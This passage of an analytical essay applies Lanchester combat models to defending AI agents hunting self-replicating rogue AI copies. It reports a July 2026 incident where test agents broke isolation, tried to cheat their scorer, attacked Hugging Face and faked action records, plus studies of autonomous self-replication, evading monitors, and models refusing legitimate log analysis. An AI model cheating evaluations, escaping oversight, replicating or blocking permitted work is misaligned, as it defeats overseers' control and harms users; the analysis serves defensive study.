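| Lohn's independent attempts | Layers, from 3 to 6 | The chance of a breach in 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 0.1% |
| Lohn's learning attackers | Layers, from 3 to 6 | Average failures before a breach rise from 27 to 54 |

Numbers compound, in the sense of lowering the exchange ratio, only in the battle, where the ratio falls from 0.59 to 0.26. Adding layers against independent attempts brings a larger gain than the square law would, but layers protect a target without removing any attackers. Tools and layers are also not the same as defenders. Doubling the number of defending AI agents doubles the number of layers only if the agents can build and maintain twice as many that fail independently, without making the system too slow or awkward to use.

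A defender also has to protect more than one target. If 1,000 organisations each have four such layers and each faces 1,000 independent attempts, about 95 will suffer a breach. Reducing the chance of even one breach among them to about 9.5% would take three more layers at every organisation, or 3,000 in all.

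## One hundred defenders to each rogue copy, calculated under each law

Suppose that 100,000 defending AI agents (B₀) face 1,000 copies of a rogue AI (R₀). Each unit on either side puts one opponent out of action per day when it has a target, so β = ρ = 1 per day. "Lost" means put out of action. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast.

| Conditions | Defenders lost | Copies left | Defenders lost per copy removed | Duration |
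|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square law: every defender can reach a copy | 5 | 0 | 0.005 | 14 minutes |
| At most five defenders can work on one copy | 200 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 days |
| Linear law: one-on-one duels | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 6.9 days |
| Copies hidden among 1 million machines, blind search | about 10,560 | 0 | 10.6 | 76 days |
| Copies hidden among 10 million machines, blind search | 100,000 | 500 | 200 | 157 days |
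| The same 10 million machines, 1% target information | about 500 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 day |

Each duration is the time until only one copy or no defenders remain. Starting numbers and kill rates are the same in every row, but the number of defenders lost per copy removed varies by a factor of 40,000.

### The working of each row

Under the square law, 99,995 of the 100,000 defenders survive a battle against 1,000 rogue copies, since √(100,000² − 1,000²) ≈ 99,995. In *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, Kearney and Martin (2019) let chance decide which side loses the next unit. They found that when one side is overwhelmingly likely to win, its number of survivors is usually close to what the ordinary equations give. With 100,000 defenders against 1,000 rogue copies, the defenders would lose between one and ten agents in about 98% of battles.

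If at most five defenders can work on one copy, the 1,000 copies occupy 5,000 defenders at first and the other 95,000 wait. The defenders lose one agent for every five copies they remove, or 200 in all. When only 100 copies remain, they occupy just 500 defenders.

Limiting the total number of defenders at work has a different effect. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, analysed forces that must hold some of their units in reserve. One of their examples is the battle of Ein-A-Tinna in 1982, where the terrain forced 30 Israeli tanks into a single column, so six Syrian tanks faced them one at a time. If 5,000 defenders can work at once, but any number can attack the same copy, the defenders lose 1,000²/(2 × 5,000), or 100. All 5,000 stay busy until the end, so they finish in under five hours.

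In duels, the defenders lose one agent for each copy they remove, or 1,000 in total. Under area fire, they also lose 1,000 if units on both sides have the same kill rate per target. But if each unit initially removes one opponent per day, the daily rates per target are 1/1,000 for a defender and 1/100,000 for a copy. The defenders then lose only ten agents, so a linear law can be nearly as favourable to them as the square law.

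When the copies hide, β = 1 means a defender can check one machine per day and remove any copy it finds there. Deitchman's ambush equation gives the number of surviving defenders as √(B₀² − 2PR₀). With a million machines, that is √(10¹⁰ − 2 × 10⁹), or about 89,440.

With ten million machines, the number under the root is negative, so the defenders run out first. On the first day they check 1% of the machines and find about ten copies, while the copies put about 1,000 defenders out of action. In total, the defenders remove B₀²/(2P) = 500 copies before the last defender is gone.

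In the last row, the defenders guide 1% of their effort to real targets. A thousand guided defenders remove about 1,000 copies in the first day, and the blind search adds little. Copies average about 500 during that day, so the defenders lose about 500 agents.

If blind searchers kept a perfect shared record and the copies never moved, the searchers would lose about 5,130 agents among a million machines and fight to an exact draw among ten million.

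### A little information against many more defenders

Doubling the defenders to 200,000 halves their expected losses under the square law, from five to 2.5. It does not change their losses in duels or when only five can work on one copy. If the defenders have to search blindly among a million machines, doubling their number reduces their losses to about 5,060. Among ten million machines, they win instead of being defeated, but lose about 58,600 agents.

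With 1% target information, the original 100,000 defenders lose only about 500. Without target information, it would take about 20 million defenders, 200 times as many, to keep losses that low.

Even 0.004%, the effort of four defenders in 100,000, is enough for a draw and makes up for a shortfall of about 41,000 blind searchers. If target information falls in proportion to the number of copies left instead of staying constant, a draw takes an initial 0.01%, or ten defenders, and a force that starts with 1% loses about 1,000 agents instead of 500.

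*Note on the Combat Value of Intelligence and Command Control Systems* used equations like Lanchester's and similarly found that more efficient intelligence and command could be equivalent to a substantial increase in numbers. But Atkinson and colleagues found that once a force could guide about 3% of its effort, having 1% more units helped more than guiding another percentage point of it. That result applies when there are only as many hiding places as opponents.

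In this contest, that means 1,000 machines for 1,000 copies, and even perfect information would only reduce the defenders' losses from ten agents to five. With ten million machines, an extra percentage point of information helps the defenders more than a 1% increase in their numbers, until they have enough information to guide about half their effort.

### Rogue copies a hundred times as effective

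Now suppose each copy puts a hundred defenders out of action per day, while β stays at one. The last column gives the value of ρ/β that would make each fight even.

| Conditions | Defenders lost if ρ = β | Result if ρ = 100β | ρ/β for an even fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 5 | 501 defenders lost | 10,000 |
| At most five defenders per copy | 200 | 20,000 defenders lost | 500 |
| Duels | 1,000 | Both sides wiped out | 100 |
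| 1 million machines, blind search | about 10,560 | All defenders lost, 950 copies left | 5 |
| 10 million machines, blind search | 100,000 | All defenders lost, 995 copies left | 0.5 |
| 10 million machines, 1% target information | about 500 | About 91,900 defenders lost | 101 |

In the first three rows, the defenders' losses rise a hundredfold. Under the square law these losses are still a small part of their force, but in duels they are the whole force. Blind searchers among a million machines go from winning easily to losing badly, because they can match copies at most five times as effective as themselves.

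The bottom row is close to a draw. If the defenders relied on guided effort alone, both sides would run out at the same time, but the few copies they find by chance leave them with about 8,100 agents. An error of 1% in the estimate of ρ could change the winner, even though the defenders appeared to win easily when the kill rates were equal.

Two restrictions together can defeat defenders who would have won under either one alone. Suppose the kill rates are equal again, the copies hide among a million machines, and only 5,000 defenders can search at once. Reserves, which the copies cannot attack, replace each defender lost. The defenders eventually lose all 100,000 agents, and about 510 copies remain.

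Atkinson and colleagues also considered a side that withdraws before it is wiped out. If all 100,000 defenders search the million machines but give up after losing 10% of their force, they stop after about 32 days with 50 rogue copies left. They would have lost only about 560 more defenders finding the last 50, but the search would have taken more than another month.

### Searching one network at a time

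Dividing the ten million machines into separate networks gives the defenders another choice. Suppose there are ten networks, each with a million machines and 100 copies, and the defenders have no target information. If they send 10,000 agents to each network, they remove 50 copies per network, or 500 in all, and lose all 100,000 agents.

Slavík and Švígler showed that an even split is a poor choice for a force that is too small to win everywhere and cannot move its survivors. To remove the most opponents, it should send each battlefield either just enough units to clear it or none, with at most one exception. Each network here needs about 14,140 defenders, so the force can clear seven networks and remove 700 copies, though it still loses nearly all its defenders.

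If the defenders can move, they do better still by sending all their agents through the networks one at a time. They clear all ten and lose about 10,560 agents, provided that the copies in the other networks neither attack nor move in the meantime. If those copies can attack from wherever they are, this advantage disappears. The defenders also need some way to tell when a network is clear.

### Copies that multiply

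Now suppose the copies cannot hurt the defenders but can make more copies. All 100,000 defenders survive, and the replacement threshold decides the contest.

When the defenders search ten million machines blindly, they check 1% of them per day, so each copy lasts 100 days on average. They can clear the copies only if the number of copies would otherwise grow by less than 1% per day, a doubling time of more than about 69 days. Doubling the number of defenders halves that limit to about 35 days.

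Carpenter (2026), in *Cyber Power Through Propagation Control*, expresses this kind of threshold as a reproduction number, the average number of machines that one compromised machine infects when the rest are still vulnerable. Here, each copy must make fewer than one new copy, on average, in its 100 days.

With 1% target information, the guided defenders remove about 1,000 copies per day, however many copies there are. They can keep up with an initial 1,000 copies if the doubling time is more than about 17 hours. The minimum doubling time rises to about 33 hours for 2,000 copies and falls to less than two hours for 100. It does not fall like this if target information becomes scarcer as the number of copies declines.

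Laboratory experiments give some idea of how these limits compare with the speed of current systems. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 others, all with known types of weakness. In seven days it spread to an average of 20.4 of them. At a constant exponential rate, growing from one machine to 21.4 in that time would mean doubling about every 38 hours, though growth was probably faster at first, when there were more machines left to infect.

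At that rate, each copy in the invented contest would make about 44 others before defenders searching blindly found it, and they would need about 4.4 million agents to keep up. With 1% target information, the original 100,000 defenders could clear 1,000 copies in about 1.3 days. If they started two days late, they would face about 2,400 copies, slightly more than they could control.

The comparison probably overstates how fast copies of a model could multiply. Guan and colleagues counted the machines under the worm's control. Most infected machines in the experiment had no GPU and sent their reasoning tasks elsewhere, so the count could be higher than the number of running copies of the model.

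Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested AI agents that broke into a server and installed a complete, working copy of a model. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In one test, a model passed through three servers in different countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If every copy could make another each hour, defenders with 1% target information could contain an outbreak only if it had no more than about 60 copies when they began. An outbreak of 1,000 copies would grow far too fast for them to contain.

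Outside the laboratory, replication would probably be slower. The researchers told the agents where to find the servers, which had simple weaknesses and no additional defences. Even so, the most successful openly available model produced a working copy in only a third of the attempts it did not refuse. Air and colleagues expected the main obstacle to be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

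## Which conditions a defender AI workforce and a rogue AI would meet

In the invented contest, the same 100,000 defenders had very different outcomes because each row changed what the two sides could find, reach and remove. Nobody has yet seen a large conflict between defending AI agents and a rogue AI, so the evidence on these conditions comes from laboratory tests, police action against networks of hijacked computers, and one real attack in which hundreds of AI agents worked together.

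### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later sent two of its staff and a contractor to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model.

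Many of these agents had tasks with no valid solution, and they were trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat. They ran on OpenAI's own account, so the incident is better evidence about how AI agents mass for an attack than about how a rogue AI would survive one.

Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of others dropped their earlier projects, and the share of the message board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon a second agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and overnight the group spread much further through the company's infrastructure. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven of the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know what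 it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

### Finding the copies

A copy can only hide on hardware that can run it. By Epoch AI's figures, an instance of GPT-5 uses 36 H100 chips and the world has about 20 million H100s, so a model of that size has at most 560,000 places to hide. Smaller models have more. The most successful openly available model in the tests by Air and colleagues ran on a single data-centre chip, and Anthropic has run another on a set of cheap television boxes. The table uses Deitchman's condition for an even fight against 1,000 copies, with equal kill rates and no target information. It assumes that checking any one of the chips or boxes a copy runs on reveals the copy.

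| What one copy runs on | Places to hide | Defenders needed for an even fight |
|---|---|---|
| 36 H100 chips, out of 20 million | 560,000 | 33,000 |
| One H100 chip, out of 20 million | 20 million | 200,000 |
| 15 television boxes, out of an assumed billion devices | 67 million | 365,000 |

Household devices, which look like the best place to hide in the bottom row, run large models very slowly. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) recounts that Anthropic bought 15 Android boxes for about $55 each and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, which is a seventh of what Epoch AI counts as a person's thinking in a working day. At that rate, a million boxes would produce about 2.2 billion tokens a day, compared with the 19 trillion a day that GPT-5 was producing in October 2025.

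Under Deitchman's condition, a rogue AI gains nothing from having a hundred times as many hiding places if its copies work a hundred times more slowly there. Most copies fast enough to be dangerous would need data-centre chips, and the owners of those chips can see and measure their use.

The owners could also leave a rogue AI fewer places to hide by checking their own machines. The five largest hold 71% of the world's tracked AI computing power. If they could rule out copies on all of it, the number of defenders needed for an even fight elsewhere would fall by 46%. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommended that governments track computing resources and warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected the danger.

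Metering shows how much computing power a customer uses, but not necessarily what the customer uses it for. One copy on 36 chips would have used less than 0.01% of the computing power OpenAI used to run its models in late 2025. A thousand copies would have used 7.5%, which would be much harder to overlook in one company's accounts than if it were spread over many. Human allies who rent servers in their own names, as Karnofsky imagined, would make the copies look like ordinary business.

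The July incident shows that an owner can miss what happens on its own machines. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, yet they used the message board for days. The 1,200 agents were a small part of a much larger test, and most of their work looked like the work around them. Heavy traffic did expose an earlier group of agents. On 4 July it caused an outage in an internal system, and a security investigation began the next day.

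Defenders gain target information as attackers expose themselves, as in Schaffer's ambush. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company discovered an intrusion through a pattern in its security alerts, which it used language models to sort. The company's AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. But the intruders had already moved through several of its internal clusters over a weekend.

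Defenders can also lose target information if the intruders tamper with the evidence. METR found faked records of actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts from July. All seemed to be small tests, and METR said it might have missed more sophisticated ones. A June progress report by METR (2026) found that AI companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but that their quality varied and agents could disable or fool some of them. Defenders facing a capable AI would have to keep working to maintain their target information.

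Finding an intruder on one network does not reveal where it is running. Three days after shutting out the last agents, Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it had already spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

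That pessimism fits the bottom rows of the table, where copies are spread over millions of machines and defenders don't know where to look. It fits less well if the copies need large, metered clusters. The participants were also judging a scenario that began after the copies had spread, so we can't infer much from their view about the chances of catching a rogue AI early.

### Making removals last

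Attempts to dismantle botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, show how quickly an opponent can replace its losses. In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners tried to disable the servers that controlled TrickBot, a botnet used to deliver ransomware. Microsoft reported that it first identified 69 servers and disabled 62. TrickBot's operators then tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58. In about a week it had disabled 120 of 128 servers, but TrickBot recovered.

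Police went further against Emotet, another botnet. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries seized control of its servers. The US Justice Department said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers since April 2020. Police used the captured servers to send the infected machines a program that deleted Emotet on 25 April 2021. Emotet returned that November, when its operators used computers infected with TrickBot to rebuild it.

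Both operations could disable many machines at once because a small number of servers controlled them. A rogue AI whose copies can each act alone has no such centre, so, as Air and colleagues put it, "every copy must be disabled". But a rogue AI might be easier to remove for good. Emotet came back because people who could rebuild it were still free. If a rogue AI has no human helpers and defenders delete its last copy, nobody could restart it.

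That holds only if the model itself is no longer available. In some tests by Air and colleagues, agents that had broken into a server worked out, without prompting, that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of transferring it from their own machine. Even if defenders remove every running copy of such a model, somebody can start another.

In 2024 METR described a "rogue replication" threat, in which AI agents acquire computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters. METR still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for the threat and concentrated on measuring general autonomy. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have since given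 replication less weight in their safety policies too.

Over the same period, models became much better at it. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of attempts in tests by Air and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) succeeded in 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. These systems copied an openly available model because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

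Copies could make further copies, but less reliably. One openly available model succeeded in 19% of first attempts. Its copies succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second server, and the copies they made succeeded in 6% of attempts on a third. Each server had a different weakness, so the decline may reflect harder targets rather than worse copies.

Even a low success rate can produce fast growth. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and 9% of attempts succeed, the number of copies doubles about every eight hours. At 81%, it doubles every 70 minutes. Both are faster than the 17-hour doubling time that defenders in the invented contest could handle when they faced 1,000 copies with 1% target information. Growth would slow as the easy targets ran out.

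In October 2026 Anthropic published tests on household devices, which are far more numerous. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and stronger models could complete the whole replication process when Anthropic removed some security steps. Saxton reports that in one test GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. Anthropic called this an upper bound because the devices lacked a normal access check, and said, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

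Anthropic expected that gap to close soon. It warned that cheap models might be only months away from spreading between such devices on their own (Nolan, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, 2026), and said that a replicator of this kind "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026). METR similarly expected "rogue deployments", or agents running without permission, to become substantially more robust in the coming months (Vermes, *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*).

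Incomplete removal buys surprisingly little time against copies that multiply. Suppose that 1,000 copies double every eight hours whenever defenders leave them alone.

| Copies removed | Copies left | Time until there are 1,000 again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 27 hours |
| 95% | 50 | 35 hours |
| 99% | 10 | 53 hours |
| 99.9% | 1 | 80 hours |

Each tenfold reduction in the number of survivors delays the return by only another 27 hours. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, therefore divides a response into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone restores those services. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, and that lifting containment too early would undo the response's progress. Dormant copies are hard to find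 because they make no attacks and use hardly any computing power.

Defenders can make it harder for survivors to spread. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had entered, closed the flaw that let them in and revoked the stolen credentials. Deleting a copy lowers the number of Reds, while closing the flaw removes a place where new copies could go, which reduces the growth rate g in the replacement equations. Copying a repair to a million machines may take very little work, so a small team that finds and fixes a common flaw could achieve more than a large team that deletes copies one at a time.

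On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that an earlier group of agents had used to communicate, which erased their message board. By 8 July, agents in the new test had started another board, so the erasure had removed only what the next agents could rebuild.

### Massing agents and dividing defenders

The square law applies only when many units can act on the same opponent. The July attackers came close to this at the level of a whole company, with about 700 agents targeting Hugging Face. Many specialised in one part of the attack, and a few handed out assignments. METR traced the assignments of nine out of thirty randomly chosen agents to a single coordinator in the days before the attack. It also concluded that the group reached some milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. For example, some agents ran experiments that gave the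 others information but risked failing their own tasks.

The same coordinator also complained of "too many duplicate efforts". The agents developed rules for claiming a job or telling others to wait, but did not always follow them. METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not fooled the test's scorer, which was their main aim.

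The two most important advances came from individual agents, and the others quickly used them. Large numbers probably helped by making an early success more likely. If 700 agents try independent approaches and each has the same small chance of success per hour, the average wait for a first success is 1/700 of one agent's. If they work in groups of ten that all try the same thing, the wait is ten times as long. Doubling the number of independent approaches halves the wait, so the gain is proportional rather than squared.

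The number of defender agents that can usefully work at once would depend on the task. Agents can divide up a search through 17,000 log entries, and Hugging Face's analysis suggests that this works well. Deleting a copy of the rogue AI from a machine that defenders already control may take one agent and a few commands, so more agents would not help. The cap k on how many units can usefully engage one opponent would therefore be large for the search and probably close to one for the deletion. No published test has measured k for either task.

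The defender AI workforce also belongs to many owners. Suppose that the 100,000 defenders are split evenly among 1,000 organisations, which cannot help one another, and that 1,000 rogue copies attack one organisation at a time. If kill rates are equal and every condition of the square law holds, the rogue copies would lose about five of their number in the first fight. They could defeat 100 organisations before running out, destroying 10,000 defenders. If all the defenders had fought together, they would have beaten the 1,000 copies and lost five agents.

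Divided in this way, the defenders are only as strong as about 3,160 defenders fighting together (√(1,000 × 100²)). Their effective advantage in numbers falls from a hundred to one to about three to one.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one. Among them are that defenders outnumber attackers and that attackers choose whom to strike and when. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, and that there is no single answer for cyber conflict as a whole. Small organisations would remain a weak point because they cannot afford large teams or the best defenders.

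The July attack fits the argument about choice. The agents picked Hugging Face, and most of the group had joined within hours. The defence depended on at least three companies. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not its source, which was OpenAI, the company running the agents. Hugging Face also had to ask a cloud provider to shut the agents out of a hijacked machine hosted by the provider.

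Defenders can partly overcome this division because they do not have to send agents to every target. Lohn points out that much defensive work happens away from the targets, at companies that write software, repair its flaws and monitor their customers' systems. Unlike troops, a repair can be copied, so when agents at one software company fix a flaw, every customer who installs the repair benefits. Warnings about an attacker's methods can spread in the same way.

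Copies that refuse to do a job do not count towards B, however many of them a data centre could run. When Hugging Face began its analysis, it tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company had to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

### Attacks on the defenders themselves

In July the agents targeted Hugging Face's servers, credentials and data, and there is no sign that they disabled any of its defending agents. That makes this one-sided attrition, in which adding defenders can end the attack sooner but can't reduce the defenders' losses, because they have none.

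A rogue AI could make the fight more like a battle by disabling the agents that monitor it or taking away their computing power. OpenAI reported that agents got into more of its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, so attacks on the systems that run and supervise AI agents are realistic. Cutting off a data centre would stop thousands of defenders at once rather than one by one, and a larger force in the same building would lose more agents.

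Subverting a defender would be worse than disabling it, because the defender would change sides. Suppose that every defender Red overcomes becomes another Red. The equations are

dB/dt = −ρR

dR/dt = −βB + ρR

The two sides are evenly matched when both shrink at the same proportional rate. If n is the number of defenders per copy at that point, this means

βn² − ρn − ρ = 0

With equal kill rates, n is about 1.62, so the defenders need 62% more agents than Red. Under the ordinary square law, equal numbers would be enough. The difference is much larger if the copies are more effective. When each copy has a hundred times a defender's kill rate, the defenders need 101 agents per copy instead of ten. In the invented contest, 100,000 defenders beat 1,000 such copies under the square law and lost only 501 agents. They would narrowly lose if the copies could convert defenders.

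This is an extreme case, since a captured agent would probably be less effective than a rogue copy and defenders could shut it down. But defenders that run on the same model may share a weakness, in which case many could change sides at once.

METR faced a mild version of this problem in its investigation. It used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran the same model. The analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and once played down a plainly deceptive act. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. Using several unrelated models would reduce the risk of a shared failure but make the defenders harder to coordinate.

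### The law that fits each task

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND researcher Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do on its own, at short notice, about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. One option was to send "hunter/killer AI" into infected systems to remove the rogue AI. Vermeer thought the hunters might have an important advantage because they could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on scattered devices. But people would have to keep control of the hunters, and the necessary restrictions might leave the hunters unable to compete.

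The value of the extra computing power depends on whether the copies fight back. Suppose the restrictions halved each hunter's kill rate. If the copies left the hunters alone, the defender would need twice as many hunters to compensate. If the copies could disable hunters, Deitchman's equations would be a better guide, and 41% more hunters would be enough, although some hunters would be disabled.

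Defending systems fits neither of Lanchester's laws, because a rogue copy that fails at one target can try another. Lohn found that independent layers of protection help a great deal. However, extra defender agents may add little if they all watch the same logs with the same model. Extra agents also cannot shorten the wait for human approval or the time taken by steps that must happen in sequence.

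Denying the rogue AI computing power depends mainly on who controls the hardware. The process that stopped so many agents on 12 July did not have to outnumber them or find them one at a time. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection works badly, and denying computing power is the clearest example. Switching off a data centre stops every copy running there, including those defenders have not found.

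Suppose that 1,000 copies of a rogue AI are spread in proportion to the world's AI computing power, and the five largest owners stop every program they cannot identify on their own chips. About 290 copies would remain elsewhere. If those doubled every eight hours, they would number 1,000 again after 14 hours. Smaller owners would also have to deny the copies computing power, or hunters would have to find the remaining copies quickly.

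Gruetzemacher proposes stronger measures for more severe incidents. The mildest are closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and sending in defensive AI. Next, a coordinated international response would shut down networks and deny computing power. The most extreme measures would cut off electricity and industrial production, and Gruetzemacher would accept catastrophic damage only to prevent an existential catastrophe. Defenders use the same chips, networks and power, so each step would also reduce how many agents they could run.

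Vermeer examined two drastic forms of denial and found serious problems with both. High-altitude nuclear explosions might damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and ordinary buildings might protect much of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack. Shutting down the Internet would involve more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. A shutdown might slow the rogue AI's spread but would not remove the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the Internet.

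Vermeer concluded that none of the options was likely to be reliable, though AI tools seemed more promising than the other two. The study excluded local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so its conclusion applies to a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, and much less to one that still depends on a few large clusters.

| Defenders' task | What twice as many defending agents achieve | Closest law |
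|---|---|---|
| Hunting copies that do not attack the hunters | Half the search time, or the ability to cope with twice the growth rate | Linear |
| Hunting copies that can disable the hunters | Up to four times the fighting strength, but many hiding places can cancel the gain | Deitchman's mixed law |
| Guarding systems | More protection if the agents add independent layers, little if they repeat the same checks | Neither |
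| Denying computing power | Little, unless the agents help to identify which machines to switch off | Neither |

The full square law would most likely apply inside a shared data centre where defending agents and rogue copies could see and stop one another's programs. Another of Vermeer's proposals, "digital vermin", would deliberately create something like this, using programs that copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needs. Each side could then reach the other, and every program it stopped would reduce the pressure on its own. But a stopped program can restart in seconds, so superior numbers would compound only if the winning side could also prevent restarts, which whoever controls the machines can do without a battle.
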